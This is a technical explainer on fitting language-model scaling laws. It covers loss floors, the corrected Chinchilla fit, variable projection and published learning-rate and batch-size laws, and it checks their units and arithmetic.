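If the formula were exact, E would be the entropy of the text, the average loss of a predictor that knew the true probability of every continuation. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) describes the straight-line law as an approximation valid only far above this floor. Like any loss, E depends on the text and the tokenizer.

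Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In this notation both exponents are positive. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The loss approaches E only if both N and D grow without limit. If D is fixed, the loss of ever larger models levels off at E + B/D^β, which is higher than the entropy.

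Leaving out the constant can substantially change the fitted exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six public Pythia models, each trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without the constant. The two fits differed by nearly a factor of two in the exponent and almost a factor of ten in mean squared error.

Under the rule D = 20N, both terms shrink as N grows. If α and β are similar, the sum of the terms is close to a single power of N, and the one-variable formula fits well.

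### Refitting the seven losses

The simplest way to include a floor is to choose a value for E, subtract it from every loss, and fit a straight line to the logarithms of what remains:

ln(L − E) = ln A + α·ln N

With E = 1.0, the seven remainders run from 2.485 at 35 million parameters to 1.326 at 2.4 billion. Their logarithms average 0.5848, and the least-squares formulas give a slope of −1.951/13.157 = −0.148. For 10 billion parameters, ln N is 3.4496 above the average of the seven models, so

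ln(L − 1) = 0.5848 − 0.1483 × 3.4496 = 0.073

and L = 1 + 1.076 = 2.076. The table repeats this for four values of E. The third column is the root-mean-square difference between the fitted and observed losses, and the last three columns are predictions.

| Floor E | Exponent | Typical error | 4 billion | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.095 | 0.012 | 2.205 | 2.021 | 1.30 |
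| 0.5 | −0.116 | 0.007 | 2.216 | 2.043 | 1.40 |
| 1.0 | −0.148 | 0.003 | 2.233 | 2.076 | 1.54 |
| 1.5 | −0.207 | 0.017 | 2.258 | 2.127 | 1.74 |

The trained models reached losses of 2.224 at 4 billion parameters and 2.090 at 10 billion. A floor of E = 0.75 reproduces the first loss, but reproducing the second requires a floor of nearly 1.2. Imperfect tuning at 10 billion could explain the difference.

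### Why the floor and the exponent trade off

On a log-log plot of L against N, the slope of the curve at any point is

α·(L − E)/L

A higher floor leaves a smaller fraction of the loss above it, so α must be more negative to give the same slope. In the middle of the data, the loss is about 2.81 and the slope is −0.095. With E = 1.0, α must be about −0.095 × 2.81/1.81 = −0.148, and with E = 1.5 about −0.205. Both are close to the fitted values.

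Fits with different loss floors E can all match the average slope, and they differ only in how much the curve bends. With E = 1.0, the slope flattens from −0.106 at the smallest model to −0.085 at the largest. With E = 1.5, it flattens from −0.118 to −0.073. The losses must be measured precisely enough to detect this difference.

In this case they are, if the formula is right. The best-fitting floor is about 0.9, and values from 0.75 to 1.0 fit almost as well. With a floor of E = 1.5, the curve misses the smallest model's loss by 0.035, about ten times the seed noise that Fong and colleagues measured.

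But leaving the embeddings out of N reverses the bend, as the straight-line fit showed. The best-fitting floor is then below zero, so a fit that requires E to be positive would push it toward zero. The floor fitted to the same seven losses is therefore near 0.9 or near zero, depending on whether N includes the embeddings. At 10 billion parameters this choice hardly matters, since both versions predict a loss of about 2.07. It matters more at much larger sizes, where the floor makes up most of the predicted loss.

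*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found the same weakness in fits to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. Each fit used a different sample of 128 runs. The fits agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. A long extrapolation from such a fit depends mostly on its estimate of the floor, which is unreliable until the losses begin to level off.

Comparisons between systems can be less sensitive to E than the exponents themselves. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fitted losses for models trained on text and images, with six points per system over about a factor of ten in compute. Lowering E reduced every exponent, but even with E at 5% of its fitted value, the exponent for multimodal loss in one system (0.144) was about twice the exponent for text (0.073). The point at which one system would overtake another was more sensitive to E.

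E can't be higher than the lowest loss a trained model has reached on the same text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) bounded the floor for its evaluation text with the best loss of any released model it considered, 0.638 bits per byte for Kimi-K2-Base. The paper's extrapolated floor was 0.593, only 7% lower. The lowest loss for the text in the DiLoCo study was 2.083, too far above the plausible floors to narrow the range for E much.

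### The usual nonlinear fit

Trying values of E by hand works for one floor and one power law. Hoffmann's formula has five unknowns, and most studies estimate them together with the procedure that Hoffmann and colleagues used:

1. Write the constants as c = ln E, a = ln A and b = ln B, so that E, A and B stay positive whatever values the search tries. The predicted log loss is then ln(exp(c) + exp(a − α·ln N) + exp(b − β·ln D)).
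2. For each run, compute the residual r of the log loss.
3. Convert each residual to a penalty with the Huber function, which is r²/2 if r is between −δ and δ, and δ·(|r| − δ/2) otherwise. The usual δ is 0.001. Add up the penalties.
4. Choose a grid of starting points. Hoffmann's has five values of c from −1 to 1, six each of a and b from 0 to 25, and five each of α and β from 0 to 2, which makes 4,500 combinations.
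5. From each starting point, run L-BFGS, an algorithm that moves downhill and estimates the curvature from how the slope changed over recent steps. Keep the result with the lowest total penalty.

The Huber function limits the influence of failed or unusual runs. With δ = 0.001, a residual of 1% counts 19 times as much as one of 0.1%, compared with 100 times under least squares. Ordinary noise of 0.003 in a loss of 2.8 is a residual of about 0.1%, which is enough to reach the linear part of the function. The fit therefore behaves much like one that minimizes the sum of absolute errors.

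Developers often use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of a fit. They draw many new sets of runs from the original ones, allowing repeats, and refit the formula to each set. Ajroldi and colleagues drew 1,000 sets and reran the whole search over starting points for each.

The optimizer can fail without warning. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, which also fitted Kaplan's formula, the optimizer left the two scale constants almost exactly at their starting values in 183 of 900 fits and changed only the exponents.

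### What went wrong in Hoffmann's published fit

An error of this kind affected the best-known constants in the field. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI tried to reproduce Hoffmann's fit. They did not have the original losses, so they recovered 245 data points from a published scatter plot, reading each loss from the color of its point to within about 0.01. They left out five runs with very little data for their model size, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. They fitted the same formula with the same Huber penalty and starting grid.

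| | Hoffmann's constants | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The differences in E and β are far larger than chance would explain. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the refit gives

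L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974

while Hoffmann's constants give 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921. The two fits agree about the model-size term but disagree about how much loss more data could still remove.

The refit changes the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. Minimizing the formula at fixed C = 6·N·D gives a best model size proportional to C^(β/(α + β)). The exponent is 0.454 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.513 with the refit. For a model like Chinchilla, Hoffmann's constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team trained it on 20 tokens per parameter. The refit implies about 20, consistent with Hoffmann's other two methods.

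Besiroglu and colleagues identified two causes. The first, rounding, accounted for most of the visible misfit. Hoffmann's paper gives β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term 13% larger.

The second cause, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, was that the optimizer stopped too early. They had averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of summing them. The best constants are the same either way, but averaging over about 400 runs makes the objective about 400 times smaller. Changes in the objective therefore fell below the optimizer's stopping threshold before the optimizer reached the minimum.

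The same mistake made the results look very precise. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. The interval was this narrow because the optimizer also stopped early on the bootstrap samples and hardly moved from its starting point. The refit gives an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. An interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs.

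Even the corrected floor is less certain than its standard error suggests. Including the five excluded runs raises E from 1.82 to 1.89, an increase of more than twice the standard error, and raises β to 0.45. According to Epoch AI's summary of *Chinchilla Scaling*, several later studies had relied on the faulty constants, including some of Epoch's own. The recommendation to grow models and data at about the same rate did not depend on those constants, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it still holds under various changes to the analysis.

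### Near-equal fits with different forecasts

A converged optimizer still returns only one set of constants, and others may fit almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei ran the standard fit on four published data sets, then searched for constants that matched the data at least as well and gave the highest or lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between these extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

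Some of this spread comes from poor optimization, since the standard fits exceeded the lowest possible penalty by 2% to 180%. Mlodozeniec and Frei define the penalty as an average and use default optimizer settings, so early stopping may have contributed here too. But better optimization does not eliminate the spread, because on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best penalty still differed by a factor of 75 in compute.

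Their remedy searches the whole range of allowed constants by dividing it into boxes and calculating a lower bound on the penalty in each box. A box whose lower bound is worse than the penalty of the best fit found so far cannot contain the optimum, so the algorithm discards it and splits the remaining boxes further. The bounds are easy to calculate because, after a change of variables, raising any constant never lowers the predicted losses. Two opposite corners of a box therefore give the lowest and highest predictions inside it.

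A variant of the search keeps every fit within a chosen tolerance of the best one and returns the range of their forecasts. This range is more informative than a single curve, but it is not a confidence interval, because the tolerance is not based on the measured noise. It also relies on the formula being correct.

### Parabolas at fixed compute

Many developers avoid the five-parameter fit when they only want to know how to divide compute between model and data. They use another of Hoffmann's methods, which gave the exponent of 0.49. For each of several compute budgets, they train models of different sizes, setting D = C/(6N), and fit a parabola to loss against log N. They then fit a power law to the model sizes at the minima as a function of compute.

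Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, show that this method is biased even when the losses contain no noise. At a fixed compute budget C, Hoffmann's formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

The loss rises to the left of the minimum because the model is too small, at a rate set by α, and to the right because there is too little data, at a rate set by β. If α and β are equal, the curve is symmetric in log N, and a parabola through evenly spaced points has its minimum where the curve does. Otherwise one side is steeper, and the parabola's minimum shifts away from the curve's.

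When every budget uses the same range of model sizes around the true optimum, the shift is the same each time, so the fitted exponent is correct but the prefactor is wrong. On noise-free data from Hoffmann's published formula, the method underestimated the best number of tokens by 0.3% when model sizes ranged over a factor of 2 on either side of the optimum, and by 5.1% when the factor was 16. When one exponent in the formula was three times the other, the errors for the same two ranges were 1.7% and 23%.

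Developers rarely center their model sizes on the optimum because they do not know it in advance. If the centering error grows with the compute budget, it also distorts the exponent. In the simulations, this growing error and unequal exponents together produced errors of up to 35%. Czech and colleagues saw signs of poor centering in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and had a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. For this model, the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of Hoffmann's formula, when fitted to points read off Meta's published plot. Following that recommendation would waste an estimated 6.5% of the compute according to the direct fit, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

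That estimate treats the direct fit as correct, but the direct fit is also an extrapolation. Unequal exponents cannot be the main cause, because Llama 3's are nearly equal. In a simulation that used Llama 3's fitted formula and a deliberately drifting center, the waste was only 0.2%. Most of the 6.5% therefore comes from features of the actual runs. The two methods nearly agreed after Czech and colleagues removed off-center points and budgets whose curves had no clear minimum.

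### Variable projection

Czech and colleagues propose instead to fit Hoffmann's formula directly but search over only two of its five constants, α and β. Once these are fixed, N^−α and D^−β are known numbers for every run, and the formula is linear in E, A and B. Ordinary least squares, or a variant that keeps the constants from going negative, then finds the best E, A and B exactly. The algorithm tries a grid of (α, β) pairs, solves for the other three constants at each, and refines the best pair with a local search. Statisticians call this variable projection. The table of floors above relies on a similar shortcut, since fixing E left a straight line to fit.

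The two-dimensional search is much easier. In the five-dimensional search, small changes to α or β have a large effect on the fit but small changes to A or B have almost no effect, so an optimizer can satisfy its stopping rule before A and B are close to their best values. In one of Czech and colleagues' examples, the steepest curvature was 3.5 × 10¹¹ times the flattest in the five-dimensional search, compared with 11 times in the two-dimensional one. A grid of 1,024 starting points also allows 32 values per parameter in two dimensions, but only four per parameter in five dimensions.

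Czech and colleagues compared the methods on noisy artificial data with very unequal exponents and drifting centers. The table shows each method's largest error, over 9,216 fits, in the exponent for the best model size.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Parabolas at fixed compute | 716% |
| Direct fit from one random starting point | 296% |
| Direct fit in logarithms, many starting points | 44% |
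| Variable projection | 34% |

These conditions were chosen to expose bias, but even with equal exponents and perfect centering, the variance of the parabola estimates was about eight times that of the other two methods. A careful direct fit was typically about as accurate as variable projection, so the main advantages of variable projection are that it is simpler and fails less often.

Variable projection reliably finds the best constants, but it does not make the data more informative about E. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the reconstructed Hoffmann runs in several ways. Minimizing squared errors in the loss gave E = 1.905, squared errors in its logarithm gave 1.893, and a Huber penalty gave 1.827. With Hoffmann's 1.69 and Besiroglu's 1.82 and 1.89, that makes six estimates from largely the same runs, spread over 0.21. This spread is larger than the amount by which Chinchilla's loss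 exceeds the floor, which is only 0.16 according to the refit.

### Choosing the formula

Fitting a curve also requires choosing its formula. Charles and colleagues had no theory of how the loss in DiLoCo should depend on M, the number of model copies trained in parallel. They fitted four formulas to the smaller models and measured each one's average absolute error in log loss at 2.4 billion parameters.

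| Formula | Average error |
|---|---|
| A·N^α·M^β | 0.0044 |
| A·N^α·M^β + C | 0.0035 |
| A·N^(α + βM) + C | 0.0025 |
| A·N^α + B·M^β + C | 0.0043 |

In these formulas C is the loss floor. The third, in which the number of copies changes the exponent for model size, did best.

The errors are too low, however, because Charles and colleagues used the same losses to choose the constants and to measure the error. For each formula, they ran the optimizer from 256 random starting points and kept the constants that best predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter losses. Elsewhere in the study, they fitted the first formula by linear regression without using those losses, and the average error was 0.012. Choosing among 256 results by their test error probably accounts for much of the drop from 0.012 to 0.0044. The gap between the best and worst formulas is also only 0.0019, or about 0.004 in loss, which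 is little more than seed noise. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for any of the four formulas.

For model size and data, the evidence for a more complex formula is better. When Ajroldi and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula to their runs, the residuals rose with D for small models and fell for large ones, so extra data helped large models more than the formula predicted.

They first considered adding a fourth term, G/(N^δ·D^γ). Matching the pattern required a negative G, which conflicts with the expectation that more parameters or more data always lower the loss. They then used the formula from Videau and colleagues, which raises the sum of the two terms to a power k. With k below 1, a given reduction in the data term lowers the loss more when the rest of the sum is small, as it is for a large model. At the fitted k of 0.41, a small reduction lowers the loss about 1.5 times as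 much when the sum is half as large.

| | Hoffmann's formula | With the power k |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.42 ± 0.25 | 1.03 ± 0.09 |
| α | 0.281 ± 0.050 | 0.491 ± 0.030 |
| β | 0.253 ± 0.081 | 0.350 ± 0.022 |
| k | 1 (fixed) | 0.411 ± 0.033 |
| Error at 1.7 billion parameters | 0.0174 | 0.0056 |

The last row is the root-mean-square error in loss for the held-out model across its token budgets. The new formula cuts this error by two thirds, to about twice the seed noise. However, the test extends the range of model sizes by a factor of only 1.7. The advantage may be greatest when runs are sparse. On an L-shaped subset of a public data set, Videau and colleagues reduced the error for the most distant held-out runs from 9.8% to 1.6%, a far larger gain than on the full set.

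The two formulas give floors that differ by 0.39, although both predict the held-out losses to within about 0.02. With unlimited data, the excess loss would fall as N^−0.28 under Hoffmann's formula and as N^−0.20 (0.491 × 0.411) under the other, so the lower floor again goes with the slower decline.

These published constants should not be put back into the formulas. They are averages over the 1,000 bootstrap fits, and because A rises and falls with α, and B with β, the averages need not form a good fit together. For 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, they give a loss of 2.60 with Hoffmann's formula and 2.08 with the other, a gap far too large for the reported errors to explain. If a law is meant for others to use, its paper should also include the constants from a single best fit, without heavy rounding.

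### How much the fitting choices matter

In their *(Mis)Fitting* survey, Li and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's formula to the reconstructed Hoffmann data, Porian's runs, and runs of their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They changed one decision at a time and judged each fit mainly by the compute allocation it implied.

Li and colleagues found that the fitted constants sometimes depended on where the optimizer started. On the reconstructed data, starting from Hoffmann's published constants returned almost the same constants, although the full grid of starting points found a better fit. On their own runs, the full grid often gave the law furthest from Hoffmann's. They conclude that the problem has many local minima. Czech and colleagues consider that worry unfounded or fixable. Some of the apparent minima may be places where the optimizer stopped in a nearly flat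 valley, as it did for Hoffmann's team.

Switching between the Huber penalty, squared errors and absolute errors changed the results less than many other choices did, but still produced a wide range of recommended model sizes. Most of the optimizers tested reached similar answers.

The choice of runs had larger effects. Dropping all models above about 100 million parameters substantially changed the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. Fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a recommended ratio below 18 at large budgets, and fitting only runs with at least 22 gave one above 22. A fit to a narrow range of ratios can therefore appear to confirm the ratio the developer already had in mind.

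Using one learning rate for all model sizes, instead of the best rate for each, also greatly changed the fitted law. One of the fixed rates produced the lowest fitting error, so a close fit does not show that the runs were well tuned. Adding losses from the middle of training only sometimes made the fit more stable and brought it closer to Hoffmann's.

Readers often cannot check for these effects. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 28 describe how they fitted their curves, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 provide the losses or model checkpoints needed to repeat the fit.

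## Fitting the best learning rate and batch size across model sizes

The laws for learning rate and batch size come from the same regression as the straight-line loss law, with the best setting at each model size in place of the lowest loss. Charles and colleagues fitted their data-parallel learning-rate law to the best run at each of seven sizes, and their batch-size law to the minima of parabolas. They obtained

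η = 16,319·N^−0.819

B = 0.226·N^0.281

Fitting in logarithms matters more here than it does for loss. The fitted learning rate falls from 0.0108 at 35 million parameters to 0.00034 at 2.4 billion, so a 10% error at the smallest size is about three times the learning rate at the largest. A least-squares fit to the rates themselves would depend mostly on the small models and hardly at all on the large ones, which matter most for extrapolation.

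At one billion parameters, the learning-rate law gives ln η = 9.700 − 0.819 × 20.723 = −7.272, so η = 0.00069. Increasing the model size tenfold multiplies η by 10^−0.819 = 0.152, so η = 0.000105 at ten billion. The batch-size law gives batch sizes of 76 at one billion parameters and 146 at ten billion.

### Checking the units

Charles and colleagues define B as the number of tokens in a batch, but their printed law must count sequences. For a one-billion-parameter model, it gives B = 76. A batch of 76 tokens would be a small fraction of one of their 2,048-token sequences, and the model would need 262 million steps to get through its 20 billion tokens. With 76 sequences, the batch is 156,000 tokens and the run takes 128,000 steps, which is plausible. Converted to tokens, the law is B = 463·N^0.281, which gives 299,000 tokens at ten billion parameters.

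As with nats and bits, changing the unit alters only the prefactor. Mistaking the unit here would cause an error of a factor of 2,048, which is easy to spot, but smaller errors are not. Ajroldi and colleagues list four published batch-size laws without units. One is in tokens, two are in sequences of 2,048 tokens, and their own is in sequences of 4,096 tokens. They also say the best batch size for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens is about 1.6 million tokens, but their printed law gives 248 sequences, or 1.0 million tokens.

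Learning-rate laws can have the same problem through the units of N and D. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters in total and obtained

η = 38.46·N^−0.2219·D^−0.3509

For one billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of 0.00005, but the paper's table lists 0.00072 as the best. The formula is too low by a factor of about 15 at all five sizes in the table, which would happen if the fit used a different unit for N or D. The exponents are still usable, but the prefactor is not.

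### Adding a second variable

In DiLoCo, the best settings also change with the number of model copies, M. Charles and colleagues therefore fitted a joint law, y = A·N^α·M^β, which in logarithms is a plane instead of a line:

ln y = ln A + α·ln N + β·ln M

Linear regression finds the three constants from the 28 combinations of seven model sizes and one, two, four or eight copies. The results were

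η = 22,256·N^−0.883·M^0.293

B = 0.00709·N^0.470·M^0.340

Each doubling of the number of copies raises the best learning rate by 23% and the best total batch by 27%, so the batch per copy shrinks by 37%.

The joint fit uses one slope α for every number of copies M. Because Charles and colleagues trained every model size with every M, that slope must equal the average of the slopes from the four separate fits, which provides a check on the published numbers. For batch size, the separate exponents are 0.435, 0.479, 0.510 and 0.455, which average 0.470, matching the joint fit. For the learning rate they are −0.945, −0.780, −0.789 and −1.102, which average −0.904 instead of the joint fit's −0.883. The −1.102 is probably a misprint for about −1.017. With the printed value, the best learning rate for eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters would be 0.00003, a sixth of the rate for four copies, whereas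 with −1.017 the two rates are the same.

Sharing a slope also averages out some of the noise in the individual fits. Charles and colleagues recommend the joint law for setting hyperparameters partly because it did slightly better at larger model sizes.

Ajroldi and colleagues used the same regression with D as the second variable. N and D together explain 94% of the variation in the logarithm of the best batch size but only 79% for the learning rate.

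### The published laws side by side

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports training about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, and fits a law for batch size but not for learning rate. The learning rate was instead set using maximal update parameterization (μP), a way of setting up a network so that a rate tuned on a narrow model can be used on a wider one after dividing it by the ratio of their widths.

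| Study | Best learning rate | Best batch size | Unit of batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues | 3.7·N^−0.36 | 0.00037·N^0.703 | sequences of 2,048 tokens |
| Li and colleagues | 1.79·N^−0.713·D^0.307 | 0.58·D^0.571 | tokens |
| Charles and colleagues | 16,319·N^−0.819 | 0.226·N^0.281 | sequences of 2,048 tokens |
| Bergsma and colleagues | set by μP | 0.0306·D^0.383 | sequences of 2,048 tokens |
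| Zhou and colleagues | 38.46·N^−0.2219·D^−0.3509 | fixed at 4 million | tokens |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.371·N^−0.417·D^0.0862 | 0.000099·N^0.145·D^0.460 | sequences of 4,096 tokens |
| Roland and colleagues | 0.311·N^−0.308 | no published law | sequences of 1,024 tokens |

Roland and colleagues increased the batch size from 72 sequences at 50 million parameters to 2,752 at 5 billion, roughly in proportion to N^0.79, where N is the number of parameters.

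The laws that contain only N come from runs with about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the other laws makes them comparable, and it adds the exponents of N and D. For Li and colleagues, the learning-rate exponent becomes −0.713 + 0.307 = −0.41. The next table shows the results for every law that lets the batch size vary. Its last two columns give the predictions for one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens.

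| Study | Learning-rate exponent | Batch-size exponent | Rate at 1 billion | Batch at 1 billion (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | −0.41 | 0.57 | 0.0010 | 440,000 |
| Porian and colleagues | −0.36 | 0.70 | 0.0021 | 1.6 million |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | −0.33 | 0.61 | 0.0005 | 450,000 |
| Roland and colleagues | −0.31 | 0.79 | 0.0005 | 800,000 |
| Charles and colleagues | −0.82 | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 156,000 |
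| Bergsma and colleagues | – | 0.38 | – | 550,000 |

Four of the five learning-rate exponents lie between −0.31 and −0.41. At one billion parameters, inside or near the range of most of these studies, the predicted rates differ by a factor of four and the DiLoCo law is not unusual. At larger sizes, it predicts lower rates than the others. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, far beyond the range of any of the fits, it gives a rate of 0.00002, while the other four laws give rates from 0.00012 to 0.00046.

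The agreement among the four depends on the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. When D grows tenfold, the best learning rate doubles in Li and colleagues' fit but rises by only 22% in Ajroldi and colleagues' fit. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, their predictions differ by a factor of two. On 2 trillion tokens, they differ by a factor of more than five, 0.0041 against 0.00075. Many current models are trained at ratios closer to the second case.

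### Why the DiLoCo exponent stands apart

Batch size probably explains part of the difference. In the DiLoCo study, the best batch size grows slowly with model size, and smaller batches need lower learning rates. Ajroldi and colleagues measured how the best learning rate depends on N, D and batch size separately, and found exponents of −0.54, −0.25 and 0.80 in the middle of their range. If the batch size grows as N^0.605 under D = 20N, as in their own law, the learning-rate exponent is −0.54 − 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.605 = −0.31. If it grows only as N^0.281, as in the DiLoCo study, the exponent is −0.57. Slow batch growth would then account for about half of the gap between the two studies.

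The other studies follow a similar pattern. In all five, the learning-rate exponent is within about 0.1 of the batch-size exponent minus one. For Li and colleagues, 0.57 − 1 = −0.43, and the fitted learning-rate exponent is −0.41. For Charles and colleagues, the same subtraction gives −0.72, and the fitted value is −0.82. Since the number of steps is D/B, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps changes little with model size. The pattern is only suggestive, because four of the five studies are close together. The hobby-scale fit by lucaslingle is an exception, with a learning-rate exponent of −0.49 and a batch-size exponent of 0.21, but the batch-size exponent is doubtful.

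Weight decay could explain more of the gap. Bergsma and colleagues describe its role in AdamW through the update rule

θ_new = (1 − ηλ)·θ_old − η·u

where θ is a parameter, λ the weight decay and u the update proposed by the optimizer. This makes the parameter a running average of updates over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. As a fraction of the run, this is

τ = B/(ηλD)

In their experiments, the best τ did not depend on batch size up to about 2,000 sequences, and was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. The best τ is therefore constant when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed at 20. If λ is also constant, η must be proportional to B/D, which gives the pattern above.

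Charles and colleagues, however, set λ to one divided by the number of steps. The formula then reduces to τ = 1/η, so a constant τ would require a constant learning rate, which is not what they found. In the common form of AdamW, which multiplies λ by η, their weight decay would shrink the parameters by less than 1% over a whole run. Something other than weight decay must therefore set the best learning rate in their models, and it may not scale in the same way. Porian and colleagues suspected that weight decay explained why their learning-rate exponent differs by 0.11 from the one published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The predicted rates differ by a factor of two to three. A sweep of the same models under both weight-decay rules would settle the matter, but none of these studies ran one.

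Using raw best runs makes the exponent noisier but cannot explain so large a gap. With learning rates √2 apart, and the flatness and noise that Fong and colleagues measured, the best run's learning rate is typically off by about 25%. Over seven sizes spanning a factor of 69, this gives the exponent a standard error of about 0.07. The four DiLoCo fits, with the misprint corrected, suggest a somewhat larger error of 0.12. But −0.82 is 0.41 away from the nearest of the other exponents. Random errors would also make some fits too shallow and others too steep, but the data-parallel fit and all four DiLoCo fits have exponents of −0.78 or steeper.

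The range of model sizes is harder to rule out as an explanation. The laws of Porian, Roland and Ajroldi come from models below one billion parameters, whereas the DiLoCo sweeps reached 2.4 billion. If the best learning rate fell faster among larger models, a study that included them would find a steeper average slope.

Leaving the embeddings out of N in both studies does not reduce the gap between their exponents. The DiLoCo exponent changes from −0.82 to about −0.72. The exponent of Roland and colleagues would change from −0.31 to about −0.19, because only about 10 million of the 50 million parameters in their smallest model are in the layers.

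### Why the batch-size exponents disagree

The batch-size exponents range from 0.28 to 0.79 and do not cluster. Bergsma and colleagues quote DeepSeek's law as B = 0.292·C^0.3271 tokens. Under D = 20N, compute grows as N², so this law gives another exponent in N, 0.65.

One reason is that the loss changes little near the best batch size. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model at eight batch sizes and retuned the weight decay for each. The loss was 2.565 with 126 sequences per batch, 2.563 with 252 and 2.570 with 504. A parabola through these points implies that a batch size off by a factor of two raises the loss by about 0.005, roughly half as much as the same error in the learning rate.

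This makes even large differences in the exponent hard to detect. Suppose two batch-size laws agree in the middle of the DiLoCo range, but one has an exponent of 0.28 and the other 0.60. At either end of the range they differ by a factor of two, so if one of them were exactly right, using the other would raise the loss there by only 0.004, compared with seed noise of 0.003. The laws differ much more when extrapolated. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, those in the table give batch sizes from 0.5 million to 32 million tokens.

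By the same calculation, replacing a learning-rate exponent of −0.82 with −0.37 would raise the loss at the ends of the range by about 0.017, several times the noise. The DiLoCo learning-rate exponent therefore reflects a real difference in the training setup, whereas some of the disagreement over batch size may be noise.

The batch size a law recommends also depends on which variables it uses. Like Li and colleagues, Bergsma and colleagues found that the best batch size depends on the number of training tokens, D, and not on model size, N. When they plotted it against compute instead, the points fell on a separate line for each model size or each ratio of tokens to parameters. A law in compute alone, such as DeepSeek's, recommends a larger batch for a larger model even when both models train on the same number of tokens. Ajroldi and colleagues did find an effect of model size, but with an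 exponent of only 0.145. Batch-size laws that contain only N are therefore a poor choice for training on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

Tuning other settings also affects the exponent. Porian and colleagues got poor results with small batches until they added higher values of β₂ to their sweep, which also made the trend clear. Any setting that hurts small batches raises the apparent best batch size. If it does so more in small models than in large ones, the fitted exponent will be too low. Bergsma and colleagues also found that very small batches did worse, even after tuning the weight decay, and suspected that β₂ or similar settings still needed adjustment.

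### Joint and conditional optima

In the law of Ajroldi and colleagues, the best learning rate rises slightly with the token budget D, as D^0.086, assuming that the batch size is at its own optimum. Zhou and colleagues kept the batch at 4 million tokens and found that the best learning rate falls, as D^−0.351. These results do not contradict each other, because they treat batch size differently.

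Ajroldi and colleagues fitted both kinds of law to the same runs. For a batch size fixed in advance, their regression is

ln η = −6.60 + 0.80·ln B − 0.53·ln N − 0.24·ln D − 0.06·ln N·ln D + 0.08·ln D·ln B

The logarithms in this formula must have their averages over the data subtracted. Without that subtraction, the formula gives a learning rate of about 10⁻¹⁷ for a one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. With it, the constant alone gives exp(−6.60) = 0.0014, a reasonable rate for a model in the middle of the range.

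The two laws are connected through the batch size. If D increases while B stays fixed, the run has more steps, and the best rate falls with an exponent of −0.245 (the unrounded coefficient). If B is also free, its optimum grows as D^0.460, and the larger batch raises the best rate with an exponent of 0.80. The total is

−0.245 + 0.80 × 0.460 = +0.12

which is close to the 0.086 from the joint fit. For a token budget four times as large, the best rate falls by 29% if the batch stays the same. If the batch grows to its new optimum, 1.9 times the old one, the best rate rises by about 19% according to this sum, or 13% according to the joint law. The same check works for model size, where −0.54 + 0.80 × 0.145 = −0.42, the value in the joint law.

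The last term in the regression makes the best learning rate fall more slowly with D when the batch is large. Ajroldi and colleagues suggest this is because a run with a very large batch takes few steps even on a large token budget, so it still needs big updates. The second-to-last term makes the best rate fall faster with D when the model is large.

Developers often choose a batch size to suit their hardware, which makes the joint learning-rate law the wrong one to use. For 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the joint laws give a batch size of 1.0 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.00047. If the developer uses 4 million tokens per batch instead, the best learning rate is 4^0.80 = 3.0 times as high. Keeping the rate at 0.00047 would raise the loss by about 0.02, given the curvature that Fong and colleagues measured.

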